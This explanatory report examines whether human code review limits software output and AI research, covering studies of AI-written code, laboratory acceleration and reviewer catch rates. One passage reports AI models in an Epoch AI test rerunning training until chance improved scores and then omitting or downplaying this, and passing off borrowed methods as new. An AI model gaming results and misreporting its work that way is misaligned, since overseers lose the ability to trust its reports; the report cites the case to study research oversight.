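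He and colleagues also compared changes the company had labelled as AI-written with other changes by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. The AI-written changes took about 20% longer from the first human review to merging and drew 9% more human comments. They did not go through more rounds of revision, so reviewers may have spent the extra time understanding the code rather than getting it fixed. The AI-written changes might also have been harder in ways that size doesn't capture. On the other hand, late in the period the company began approving some changes automatically, which hid part of the human delay.

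### Slower review or thinner review?

Woodruff wrote that most teams facing a large volume of AI-written code end up rubber-stamping it, but withdrew the claim days later after reading Chen and Stratton's revision. However, a study by He and colleagues describes something close to rubber-stamping. That study and Chen and Stratton's measured different things in different places, which explains most of the conflict between them.

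| | Chen and Stratton, November revision | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 655 firms, 720,542 engineers | One firm, 802 developers |
| Period | January 2021 to August 2026 | January 2024 to April 2026 |
| Pull requests | Up 35.7% after a firm adopts agents | Up 3.1-fold since early 2025 |
| Capacity to review | 43.4% more review labour | 1.5 times as many reviewers |
| Time | 56.1% longer from submission to approval | AI-written changes about 20% longer from first human review to merge |
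| Comments | 38.6% more per change | Share of changes with a human comment down from 39% to 21% |
| Sign of faults | No significant change in bug reports per developer | Reverts flat |

The biggest difference is the review load. At the average firm in the Jellyfish data, review labour grew slightly faster than the number of changes. At He and colleagues' company, the number of changes grew twice as fast as the number of reviewers. A team can absorb a third more work by moving people around and letting everyone wait longer, but if the work triples, the queue will grow without limit despite those measures.

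The average number of comments per change can also rise while the share of changes with comments falls. Suppose four out of ten changes get five comments each, an average of two per change. If later only two out of ten get comments, with 14 each, the average rises by 40% while the share of changes with comments halves. Some of the extra comments in the Jellyfish data may come from AI reviewers. He et al. excluded bots from their count, and at their company bots wrote about half of all comments.

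The dates suggest that the two studies may show different stages of the same process. During 2025 the company that He and colleagues followed looked much like Chen and Stratton's average firm, with more changes arriving and approvals slowing down. It began approving changes automatically only late in the period, after the queue had lengthened. Chen and Stratton's data run four months longer, but they average over many firms, and at most of these the volume of changes has probably come nowhere near tripling. The two stages are for now a guess based largely on one company, but if volume at the 655 firms keeps rising, we should see whether they start approving changes automatically too.

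That company also had a particular reason to let changes through. Its chief technology officer had promised to double the number of merged pull requests, and reviewers who held up changes kept that number down. Jellyfish's customers shared no such target, and Woodruff suspects that firms willing to pay for engineering analytics are more disciplined than most.

Neither study measured thoroughness directly. A review can take longer because the reviewer is reading carefully or because other reviews keep interrupting. Extra comments may not be about defects, which accounted for only 14% of the comments that Bacchelli and Bird classified at Microsoft. A reviewer who approves a change without comment may have read every line and found nothing wrong. Still, reviews probably became more thorough at the firms Chen and Stratton studied, where longer reviews came with more comments and more revisions.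 At the company He and colleagues studied, the roughly ninefold rise in changes that nobody reviewed is stronger evidence of less thorough review than approvals without comment are.

### What merges, reverts and bug reports can show

Both studies found little sign that quality had fallen, but their measures can miss a lot. The weakest measure is the share of pull requests that get merged. At He and colleagues' company, it fell from 91% to 85%, which could mean that the code got worse or that reviewers remained strict. A rise would have been just as hard to interpret, because careless reviewers merge more.

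Reverts give some evidence of problems after a merge. Reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold at the company while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold, so reverts' share fell slightly. But engineers revert a change only when someone notices the fault and undoing the change is the easiest remedy. When an agent can write a correction in minutes, they may correct the code instead. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than the 2.1-fold rise in new features, but He and colleagues can't tell whether the fixes addressed old defects or new ones. They checked whether engineers were especially likely to open a bug fix within two weeks of merging an AI-written change and found no difference. That check would miss fixes by colleagues and faults that surfaced later.

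Chen and Stratton's bug reports are a more relevant measure, because each one means somebody noticed a problem with the product. Reports per developer did not change significantly after firms adopted agents, though the estimate was a slight decrease. Since pull requests rose 35.7%, this implies fewer reported bugs per change. Woodruff takes this as a sign that review works under heavy load, and thinks the gap between pull requests and finished tasks exists largely because reviewers catch faults and send the code back.

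The numbers are consistent with that reading and with others. Suppose a team used to make 100 changes containing 20 defects, and reviewers caught ten of them. The team now makes 136 changes, and users still report ten defects. If those are all the defects that reached users and the defect rate is unchanged, the new code contained 27 defects and reviewers caught 17, so the catch rate has risen from 50% to 63%. But if agents make fewer mistakes and the 136 changes contained only 20 defects, the catch rate is still 50%. Or 14 defects may have reached users, who have reported only ten so far. We can't use bug reports to distinguish these cases unless we know how many defects the code contained before review.

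Whether AI appears to make software less reliable can depend on whether bugs are counted in total or per unit of work. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* argues that it does, partly by citing Faros AI's finding that bugs rose by 9% on teams that used AI heavily. But those teams also completed 21% more tasks, so they had about 10% fewer bugs per task. They had about 45% fewer bugs per merged pull request.

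A count also gives every bug the same weight, though one fault that stops an online shop from taking orders can cost more than a thousand misplaced buttons. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, reports that Amazon's own AI agents caused a sharp rise in outages at its retail organisation. Amazon now requires a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted changes by junior colleagues. One of the 21 people Chen and Stratton interviewed also said that AI-written code had caused outages and that their employer then required senior approval. Neither Chen and Stratton's data nor He and colleagues' measures include outages. If outages often lead to such rules, weak review may be one reason companies later review code more slowly.

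He and colleagues claim only that their results are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, and Chen and Stratton's bug reports support about the same conclusion. Both sets of results could miss damage that builds slowly. If code gets harder to understand because fewer people have read it, the problems will appear later, when someone has to change it.

### How much faster review would be worth

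Chen and Stratton also use their model to simulate software output to 2031. If review continues at its current pace, output rises by 57.8% and then levels off, much as Amdahl's law predicts. If review speeds up as fast as coding does, output rises by 341.4%. Over five years, these increases average about 10% and 35% a year, respectively.

The larger figure is less certain than the levelling off, because it depends on AI coding continuing to improve and on nothing else replacing review as the bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt the second condition, because much of the extra code in their data never reached a reviewer, and the extra apps didn't lead to more use.

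The value of the extra output also depends on how review gets faster. Woodruff contrasts giving reviewers smaller changes and better tools with approving more changes automatically. Suppose reviewers now catch half of all defects and the rate of defects in new code stays the same. With 341.4% more output and the same catch rate, about 4.4 times as many defects would reach users as today. If the company sped up review by reading less, and the catch rate fell to a quarter, about 6.6 times as many would reach users.

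## Does human review limit the pace of research at AI laboratories?

AI laboratories write software mainly to run experiments and train models, so a queue of unreviewed code slows recursive improvement only if it delays research. At Anthropic, human code review was a bottleneck in June 2026, but by September the company was merging several times as many changes a day. Its research seems to have sped up much less than its coding, and code review is one of several possible reasons.

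### Anthropic's moving bottleneck

In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic called human code review a new bottleneck and warned that if people couldn't review code as fast as Claude wrote it, review would limit AI development.

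Merges then rose steeply. Willison (2026), in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, quotes an October post in which the company says it averaged around 2,500 merged changes a day in May and merged over 30,000 a day as of September. The company's chart shows about 17,000 merges a day in early September and a peak of 30,401 on 9 September. The rise was probably closer to sevenfold than the twelvefold implied by the post, because the May figure is an average and the September figure matches the busiest day.

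The unit of counting also changed. In late May, Anthropic began replacing pull requests with change requests in Antique, its own review system, and it had almost finished by mid-July. If engineers and agents submit smaller pieces of work in Antique, part of the growth comes from dividing the same work into more submissions.

Even so, people can hardly have read every change. At ten minutes each, reviewing 2,500 changes a day takes about 420 hours, or 52 people working full time. At the same pace, 17,000 changes a day would need about 350 people, and the peak day would have needed more than 600. Anthropic may have added reviewers, given them better tools or let more changes through without human review, but the number of merges isn't enough to tell which.

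One week in the chart suggests that merging code still depended heavily on people. At the end of July, in a period labelled "quiet week", merges fell from 6,000–8,000 on a weekday to under 1,000 a day. If staff were on holiday, agents merged very little on their own, so a person normally had to start the work, approve it or both. However, a temporary freeze on merging could have caused the same drop.

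In October Anthropic named a different bottleneck: source control (the system that stores code and its history), builds and automated checks. According to figures Willison quotes, the automated checks fetch about 25 million copies of the code a day, more than 800 for every change merged on the busiest day. A team of seven built a replacement for Git, the standard source control system, and the company completed the move in five months.

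The limits from human review and infrastructure probably overlapped, with Anthropic working on both at once. In date order, these statements suggest that review held the company back for a few months before infrastructure became the problem, but a post about source control will naturally describe source control as the problem. The migration took five months, so it must have begun by mid-May, before Anthropic named human review as a bottleneck. A footnote in the June text also mentions that the surge in code was straining shared infrastructure.

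Human review did not impose a fixed limit at the May level, because merges would then have stayed at about 2,500 a day. The reviewers, their tools or the rules changed in some way within four months. This evidence comes from one company with unusually good access to AI and a strong reason to hurry, but the other leading laboratories are in much the same position.

### How much faster is the research?

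Merged code is a poor measure of research. Anthropic says its own eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Some of the extra code is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude shipped over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same work. The fixes were useful, but a laboratory without Claude would not have spent four years on them, so they didn't save four years of research.

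The research organisation Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long each change by 41 core contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. In the second quarter of 2026, the estimates added up to more than 24 hours on 8% of the contributors' days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats the estimates as only an upper bound on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently.

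Estimates of the effect on research are lower. In a March poll of 130 research staff at Anthropic, respondents reported a fourfold gain in output, but the company expects the true figure was somewhat lower. By August, Anthropic believed that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

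If writing code took half of a project's time and now takes an eighth as long as it did, then by Amdahl's law the whole project finishes only about 1.8 times as fast. The other half might be code review, but it might equally be waiting for processors or interpreting results.

In September Anthropic published an estimate that Claude led, rather than just helped with, 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The estimate was based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. Their supervision has probably slowed the company only a little so far. The table assumes that the work AI leads takes the AI no time and that all other work goes at its old pace.

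| Share of work that AI leads | Speed-up if supervision takes no time | Speed-up if supervision takes a tenth of the time the work used to take |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 | 1.31 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 90% | 10 | 5.3 |
| 99% | 100 | 9.2 |

At a share of 26%, the same amount of supervision barely shows. At 99%, it takes away nine tenths of the gain.

Outsiders have examined these questions closely only once, in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, got access to much more internal information than usual. Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The redacted evidence would probably not settle these questions either, because METR says that much of it had several plausible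 interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

### A steady line at Google DeepMind

Google has reported a similar gap between code and research. It says AI generates 75% of its new code, which human developers then review, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Yet *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety report for its October model, finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", though AI is automating some components of the research while people remain involved. According to the news site Decrypt, Google DeepMind's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate, and the laboratory attributed Argon's above-trend score to more computing power and organisational investment.

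About 88% of code changes at the laboratory still needed a person to steer or contribute. This figure doesn't measure how many changes people reviewed, because a person can steer a change without reading the finished code or approve one they didn't steer. If anything, it suggests a limit that comes before review, since an agent waiting for instructions has not yet produced code to review.

At most seven weeks later, the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded more impressed. He told the *Financial Times* that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in DeepMind's recent progress and faster launches, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). He used the term in its looser sense, in which people still take part. Faisal (2026), in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*, notes that Kavukcuoglu did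 not claim that the loop runs on its own and said people would continue to oversee it.

The two accounts can both be true. If each advance is harder to find than the last, help from AI could keep progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed, and the laboratory would see a major contribution from AI without any acceleration. The report also dates from October, while the interview covered releases up to 18 November. But the faster launches are weak evidence of faster research, because the four Gemini 4 models Google released in five weeks are variants of one generation with different trade-offs between speed and depth. A chief executive also has more reason to overstate self-improvement than people writing a safety report, who may be tempted to understate it. The measured index deserves more weight than the interview, at least for the period it covers.

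### Chips and the choice of experiments

Limited computing power could also explain why code is abundant but research has sped up only modestly. An agent can write the code for a hundred experiments overnight, but the laboratory may have enough chips to run only ten. Anthropic writes that, once someone has decided what to do, doing it now takes almost no human time but still requires computing power. Its staff also produce far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

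A laboratory could find out whether processors or human review limits its research by checking where experiments are delayed. Faster approval would only lengthen the queue if approved experiments are already waiting for processors, but if processors sit idle until someone approves the next run, human approval is slowing research. Most laboratories probably see both, on different projects and at different times.

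When chips are scarce, choosing the right experiment is worth as much as buying more chips. Anthropic tested how well its models choose, using real sessions in which researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed each model only the work up to that point, and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's. According to this judge, Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, made the better suggestion 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

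These were moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so almost any sensible alternative had a good chance of winning. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, and the models won only about 20% of the time. Given win rates of 64% against bad choices and 20% against strong ones, a model that always overruled the researcher would do better more than half the time only if over two thirds of the researcher's choices were bad. Anthropic's researchers are unlikely to choose badly that often. A researcher might benefit from reading the model's suggestion before deciding, but this would keep a person at every step and give them more to read.

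Models did better than people in a more recent test. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) studied "research taste", the ability to choose good problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and measured the last two. A person or a model designs each experiment and describes it in words, and the same coding agent writes and runs the code for all of them on a single H100 chip. Any difference in the result should therefore come from the choice of experiments, not from programming skill.

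Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts for eight tasks, which included choosing training data and making models resist hostile prompts, and compared models with the best human attempt at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with chip time as the best humans (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months. Their final scores, which ignore chip time, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

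The tasks suit a machine because somebody had already chosen the problem and written the scoring program, and Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately picked tasks that are easy to verify and give quick feedback. The models also did not have to wait for anyone to approve their experiments. A run could use 40 hours of chip time within a 120-hour limit. If each experiment had needed twelve hours for approval, fewer than ten would have fitted, and a researcher who learns from every result would have lost most of the advantage.

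AI models do worse at choosing between research proposals, which a program cannot score. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had experienced AI safety researchers compare proposals and kept 92 pairs on which they expected wide agreement. They estimated that another human researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. Claude Fable 5 agreed 60% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked, so the results measure agreement with experts rather than whether the choices were right. A model with better judgement than the experts would be marked wrong whenever it correctly disagreed with them.

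### Deciding whether a result is real

Once an experiment has run, someone has to decide whether to believe the result. If they wrongly accept it, the laboratory may use its next month of computing power on a method that does nothing. Code review offers limited protection, because correct code can still lead to a false conclusion.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave two models a whole research project. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a training technique. Epoch compared their methods with a human technique in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes, taken from a recent paper that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human technique's gains, after an adjustment for how much it slowed training, and Fable's method achieved none.

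Both models reported more than that. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. In its private reasoning, Fable described these runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. The write-ups also presented borrowed methods as new. A reviewer looking for bugs in the code could have approved all of it, since repeating a training run is not a bug. Epoch's researchers found the problem only by checking the results themselves, and Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of such a model's research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of automating it.

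Good experimental design can reduce that work. In TasteVal, whoever designs the experiments sees scores on one dataset, but the final score comes from another they never see, so a lucky run helps less. An AI auditor also reads the full record, and people review only the submissions it flags. It flagged none of the official submissions from Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra or two other leading models. That may be partly because newer models cheat less than the older ones Owen and Bye studied. A hidden test set helps only when researchers know beforehand what they want to measure.

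Models are still weak at deciding what to focus on in open-ended research. When METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 an open-ended research task in June, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. By November, METR judged Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, but still unlikely to be able to automate AI research fully.

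Epoch AI's November 2026 test, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found the same weakness in newer models. Epoch graded six models by hand on tasks from its own work, using the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a serious flaw in a replacement for a human judge. Epoch is a small organisation grading its own kind of work, so the exact scores may not carry over to a laboratory that trains models, but the models' preference for their own output probably does.

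Scientists outside AI laboratories report a similar shift in the bottleneck from having ideas to testing them. In *AI in Science* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing and checking. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI helps scientists less at the laboratory bench.

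The survey is good evidence that checking can slow research in general, but much weaker evidence about human approval. A biologist with a backlog of hypotheses is often waiting for cells to grow, and changing the approval rules would not shorten that wait. At an AI laboratory, most experiments are computer programs, so the corresponding wait is for chips. A longer backlog can also be useful. A scientist who tests ten ideas a year will do better choosing from a hundred than from twenty, if someone can tell which ten are worth testing.

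### What two forecasts assume about checking

Forecasters disagree about how much this remaining human work will slow AI research over the next few years. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027. Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. The forecast makes an exception for a substantial deliberate slowdown, but not for delays caused by a backlog of unread results. The group therefore seems to assume that laboratories will speed up human checking or hand it over to AI once it becomes the main delay.

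TasteVal counts only the hours when the chip is busy, so it leaves out any time an experiment spends waiting for a person. That is reasonable for comparing models with experts, but a forecast built on this measure treats the waiting time in a real laboratory as zero, an assumption that is easy to miss. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their TasteVal results into the AI Futures Project's model, the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this substitution naive, and it also assumes that the three-month doubling continues.

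In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. This gap would slow research inside a laboratory only if people had to keep checking the open-ended work, either because AI can't judge it or because the laboratory won't allow it to.

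The tests by Epoch and METR support the first of those reasons for now. The second looks doubtful at a company like Anthropic, which replaced its review system and source control within about five months while increasing its merges several-fold. Kapoor and colleagues are writing about society as a whole, where a hospital or a court may take years to change a procedure.

Anthropic gives another reason to doubt that poor judgement will hold AI back. It argues that AI research rarely depends on brilliant new ideas, and that most progress comes from making something bigger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and trying again. If people only set directions, which is a few per cent of the work, each of them can direct far more research than before. This argument is persuasive for problems where everyone can see what broke, but less so for results like those in Epoch's experiment, where nothing had broken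 and the model reported success. A researcher directing far more work would have many more such reports to check in the same number of hours.

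## How many errors do human reviewers catch?

A reviewer's catch rate is the share of real defects that the reviewer finds. Researchers can rarely calculate it from company records because nobody knows how many defects the code contained. They can measure it by planting defects themselves or by working out the right answers before the review starts. In two such experiments, one on small ordinary programs and one on checks written by AI models, reviewers caught about half of the defects.

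### Counting what gets through

Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 changes, 100 of them faulty. If they catch 60% of the faulty changes, they reject 60 and approve 40. If they also approve all 900 good changes, about 4% of the 940 approved changes are faulty, compared with 10% of those submitted.

Now suppose agents triple the number of changes without making more mistakes per change, and reviewers, with less time for each one, catch only 40% of the defects. The number of escaped defects rises from 40 to 180.

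| Changes | Faulty | Catch rate | Escaped defects | Faulty share of approved changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 60% | 40 | 4.3% |
| 3,000 | 300 | 60% | 120 | 4.3% |
| 3,000 | 300 | 40% | 180 | 6.3% |
| 3,000 | 150 | 40% | 90 | 3.1% |

Tripling the volume at the same catch rate triples the escaped defects, but the average approved change is as safe as before. In the last row, where the agents make half as many mistakes, the average approved change is safer than at the start, yet more than twice as many defects escape. The average matters to someone who installs a single update, but a laboratory that trains a model with all of its code at once is exposed to every defect that escapes.

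Reviewers also raise false alarms, objecting to code that has nothing wrong with it. If they reject 10% of the good changes in the first row, they reject 90 good changes along with the 60 faulty ones, so most of their rejections are mistakes. False alarms take up time, because somebody has to answer the objection or rewrite working code. They also make a catch rate hard to interpret on its own, since a reviewer who rejected everything would catch 100% of the faulty changes.

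### People reviewing code that people wrote

The highest figure cited is for formal inspections, which Fagan described in 1976 in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*. Yoakum (2019) writes in *Inspect Code* that inspections can account for up to 82% of all the errors found in a piece of software. This figure leaves out errors that nobody found. If a program has 100 errors and its makers eventually find 70, inspections that found 57 of them account for about 82% of the errors found, but their catch rate is 57%. Fagan's inspections also took much more effort than modern review. Yoakum puts them at about 15% of development resources, well above the 3% that Monperrus gives, though he adds that they cut total development costs by 25–30%.

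At the other extreme, Czerwonka, Greiler and Tilford (2015), in *Code Reviews Do Not Find Bugs*, argue from experience at Microsoft that reviews often miss functional problems serious enough to block a change. As evidence, they cite the finding that only about 15% of review comments point to a possible defect. Entropic Thoughts' *Code Reviews Do Find Bugs* points out that this figure, like Bacchelli and Bird's 14%, doesn't measure the catch rate. If reviewers write 100 comments and 15 of them identify defects, they have caught every defect if the code had 15, but only a tenth of them if it had 150. Czerwonka and colleagues may still be right that reviews often miss serious problems, but the share of comments that point to defects can't establish that.

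Records of security flaws have the same gap. *Identifying the characteristics of vulnerable code changes* (2014) examined 267,046 review requests from ten open-source projects and identified 413 vulnerable changes, about one in 650, but the number that went unnoticed is unknown.

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) reports a catch rate from an experiment with 29 developers, who had been programming for an average of 11.4 years. The researchers planted 48 problems in twelve small Java and Python programs, which were 75 to 528 lines long. They left out problems that were too easy, such as a bug that crashes the program. The developers reviewed some programs with AI help and others without. In the 24 reviews without help, they found a median of 50% of the planted problems in a median of 37 minutes.

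The 50% is the catch rate for all the planted problems, not just bugs. About two thirds of those in the Python programs and more than three quarters of those in the Java programs concerned structure or documentation, because reviewers report roughly that mix in practice.

The same experiment also shows why false alarms are hard to count. The programs contained four planted problems on average, but the unaided reviewers reported 7.7. Most of the extra problems were evidently real faults that nobody had planted, since two outside developers rated their severity at 1.8 on a scale from one to three, compared with 2.2 for the planted problems.

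Reviewers also noticed different problems. On one program, three unaided reviewers reported eight problems in places where only one of them had commented. If two reviewers each caught half of the defects independently, they would catch three quarters between them. Real pairs would catch fewer, because a defect that is hard for one person to see is usually hard for the other, but a second reviewer should still find many that the first missed.

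### Security flaws and the effect of a warning

People often miss security flaws even when they know there is something to find. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 people code to review that failed to check the data it received. Of these, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. After the first review, the researchers told those who had missed the flaw that it was there. Many then found it, but 60 people, or 41% of the whole group, still did not.

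A reviewer at work gets no such warning, so the relevant catch rate is the one from the first reading, which must have been below 59%. The participants who found the flaw only after the warning had the skill to find it but hadn't been looking for it, which suggests that a company could catch more flaws by telling reviewers what to look for.

The participants also found the flaw more easily when the code made the attack visible. If a website passes whatever a customer types straight to its database, many programmers recognise the pattern because they know an attacker can type a database command there. Letting a customer order minus three shirts is the same kind of mistake, but reviewers have no well-known attack to recognise.

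In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) asked developers to find security flaws that the researchers had injected into a whole web application, Anchor CMS. A research summary republished by HackerNoon concludes from this experiment and several studies of real review comments that reviewers identify some well-known flaws, such as cross-site scripting, but are not very effective at finding security problems in general. In cross-site scripting, an attacker's code runs in other people's browsers.

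Catch rates at work could be higher or lower than in these experiments. The participants were reading unfamiliar code, whereas most reviews in Chen and Stratton's data came from people who already knew the code, which should help them catch errors. But the participants could concentrate on one task, knew that researchers would examine their answers, and had good reason to suspect faults. A reviewer at work has less reason to look hard if their last fifty approvals all turned out fine.

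### People judging what models wrote

The most careful recent measurement concerns assertions, lines of code that check whether a program's answer has the properties it should. Some researchers hope that people could read much less by reviewing a few model-written assertions instead of a whole model-written program. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, tested whether people can tell good assertions from bad ones.

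Kaufman and Murali recruited 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers. Each programmer spent 45 to 60 minutes judging ten assertions that older OpenAI models had written for short functions. Half of the assertions shown were incorrect, and the researchers had established which ones beforehand. The programmers accepted 73.9% of the correct assertions and caught 49.0% of the incorrect ones.

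At those two rates, the programmers would approve 716 of the 1,000 assertions in the earlier example, including 51 of the 100 wrong ones. This would reduce the share of wrong assertions from 10% to about 7%, but the programmers would reject 235 good assertions along with the 49 wrong ones. People might reject fewer assertions if they expected errors to be rare, but they would probably also catch fewer errors.

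Results for individual functions show how misleading a catch rate can be without the false alarms.

| What the function does | Programmers who accepted the correct assertion | Programmers who accepted the wrong assertion |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the elements that two lists share | 92% | 90% |
| Checks whether two strings of brackets can be joined so that all the brackets match | 18% | 18% |
| Checks whether any two numbers in a list are close together | 77% | 82% |
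| Checks whether three numbers are whole and one is the sum of the others | 82% | 25% |

For the function about brackets, the programmers rejected the wrong assertion 82% of the time, but they rejected the correct one just as often, so they seem to have disliked the look of both. They seem to have found both assertions plausible for the function about shared elements, where only one programmer in ten noticed that the wrong assertion failed to remove duplicates. Given the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the right answer is a single 1, but the wrong assertion has two.

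The first three functions are extreme cases, because Kaufman and Murali chose them for having the largest gaps in accuracy between the two versions. Their percentages are also rough, because only about 14 people on average judged each version of a function. But across the whole experiment, programmers rated their confidence at around four out of five whether they were right or wrong. A laboratory would therefore learn little about which approvals to double-check by asking its reviewers how sure they were.

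Programmers who caught a wrong assertion also took longer than those who accepted one, averaging 123 seconds compared with 97. They spent a little over 100 seconds on correct assertions, whether they accepted or rejected them. This doesn't prove that spending more time catches more errors, since careful people may simply be slower. But it fits the worry that hurried reviewers save time mainly on faulty changes, where more time would help most.

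Explanations written by a model did not help. Even when an explanation described the assertion exactly, programmers were no more accurate than with no explanation, and they took about 20 seconds longer. When the explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, they were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% without an explanation, and they felt more confident. The drop in accuracy was statistically significant only when compared with exact explanations. Still, the result weakens Monperrus's argument that agents can replace a colleague's knowledge by explaining a change on demand. A better model would write fewer bad explanations, but even the exact ones did not make programmers more accurate.

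Security results for model-written code come from much smaller samples. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) observed 14 people programming with an AI assistant. Only two caught security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. One saw at once that the assistant's code for updating a user's profile took the user's identity from the incoming request instead of the secure login session, which would have let anyone edit another person's profile by changing a number. The other asked the assistant whether there were further security concerns, and it raised a type of attack that the participant hadn't thought of. The remaining 12 either didn't review for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws. This suggests that people rarely look for a kind of fault that nobody has mentioned, but two in 14 isn't a catch rate for code review, because the participants were directing the assistant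 rather than approving a colleague's change.

### Experience and the AI label

The experiments give little support for having more senior people review risky code. Companies often do this, as Amazon did for AI-assisted changes by junior engineers. In Kaufman and Murali's data, programming experience did not predict accuracy, nor did skill in Python, practice with assertions or use of language models. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, developers with more years of experience found no more of the planted problems, but they were more confident in their reviews. Braz and colleagues found that people's chance of detecting the flaw depended on how often they reviewed code, so practice at reviewing may matter more than years spent programming.

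All of these participants were working on unfamiliar code, which removes much of a senior engineer's advantage. Someone who has maintained a payment system for ten years knows which harmless-looking change brought it down last time. The experiments suggest that Amazon's rule will help if the senior engineer knows the system, but may not help much otherwise.

Another common idea is to label AI-written code so that people check it more carefully. Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tested this by tracking the eyes of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations. Each participant reviewed four files of about 77 lines, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all of the code before October 2021, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a fictional AI tool. The label made participants look at a passage for longer, by up to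 60% for more complex code. It didn't change how far their eyes jumped between points, which the researchers use as a measure of thoroughness because the jumps are shorter when people read closely.

An earlier eye-tracking study found that people who spent more time looking at buggy code found more bugs, so looking longer might help. But Khojah and colleagues did not score whether anyone found the faults they planted in all four files.

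At Microsoft, telling reviewers whether an author had used AI had no visible effect on their ratings of the code or the number of comments they wrote. Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, had 447 of the company's engineers review the same four snippets, three of which contained planted bugs. Each snippet came with a short message about whether the author had used AI, which the researchers varied at random. Some engineers may have overlooked the message, but a label on a real pull request is also easy to overlook. Since 97.8% of the engineers generated code with AI themselves, they probably saw nothing unusual in an author doing the same. They did rate identical code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when its author was given a junior job title, though they didn't write more comments on it.

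Butler and colleagues report no catch rate, but some of the engineers in their experiment left no comments at all, even on snippets with planted bugs. The researchers therefore began to require at least one comment partway through, and nearly half of the reviews took place under that rule.

A label saying who wrote the code can also push people towards the wrong choice. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, showed 111 master's students and 14 professionals two model-written fixes for each of four real security flaws and asked which was better. They then told the participants, falsely, that a person had written one of the fixes and an AI the other. Most participants ignored this, but some seem to have switched to the supposedly human fix because of it, and a few said they had.

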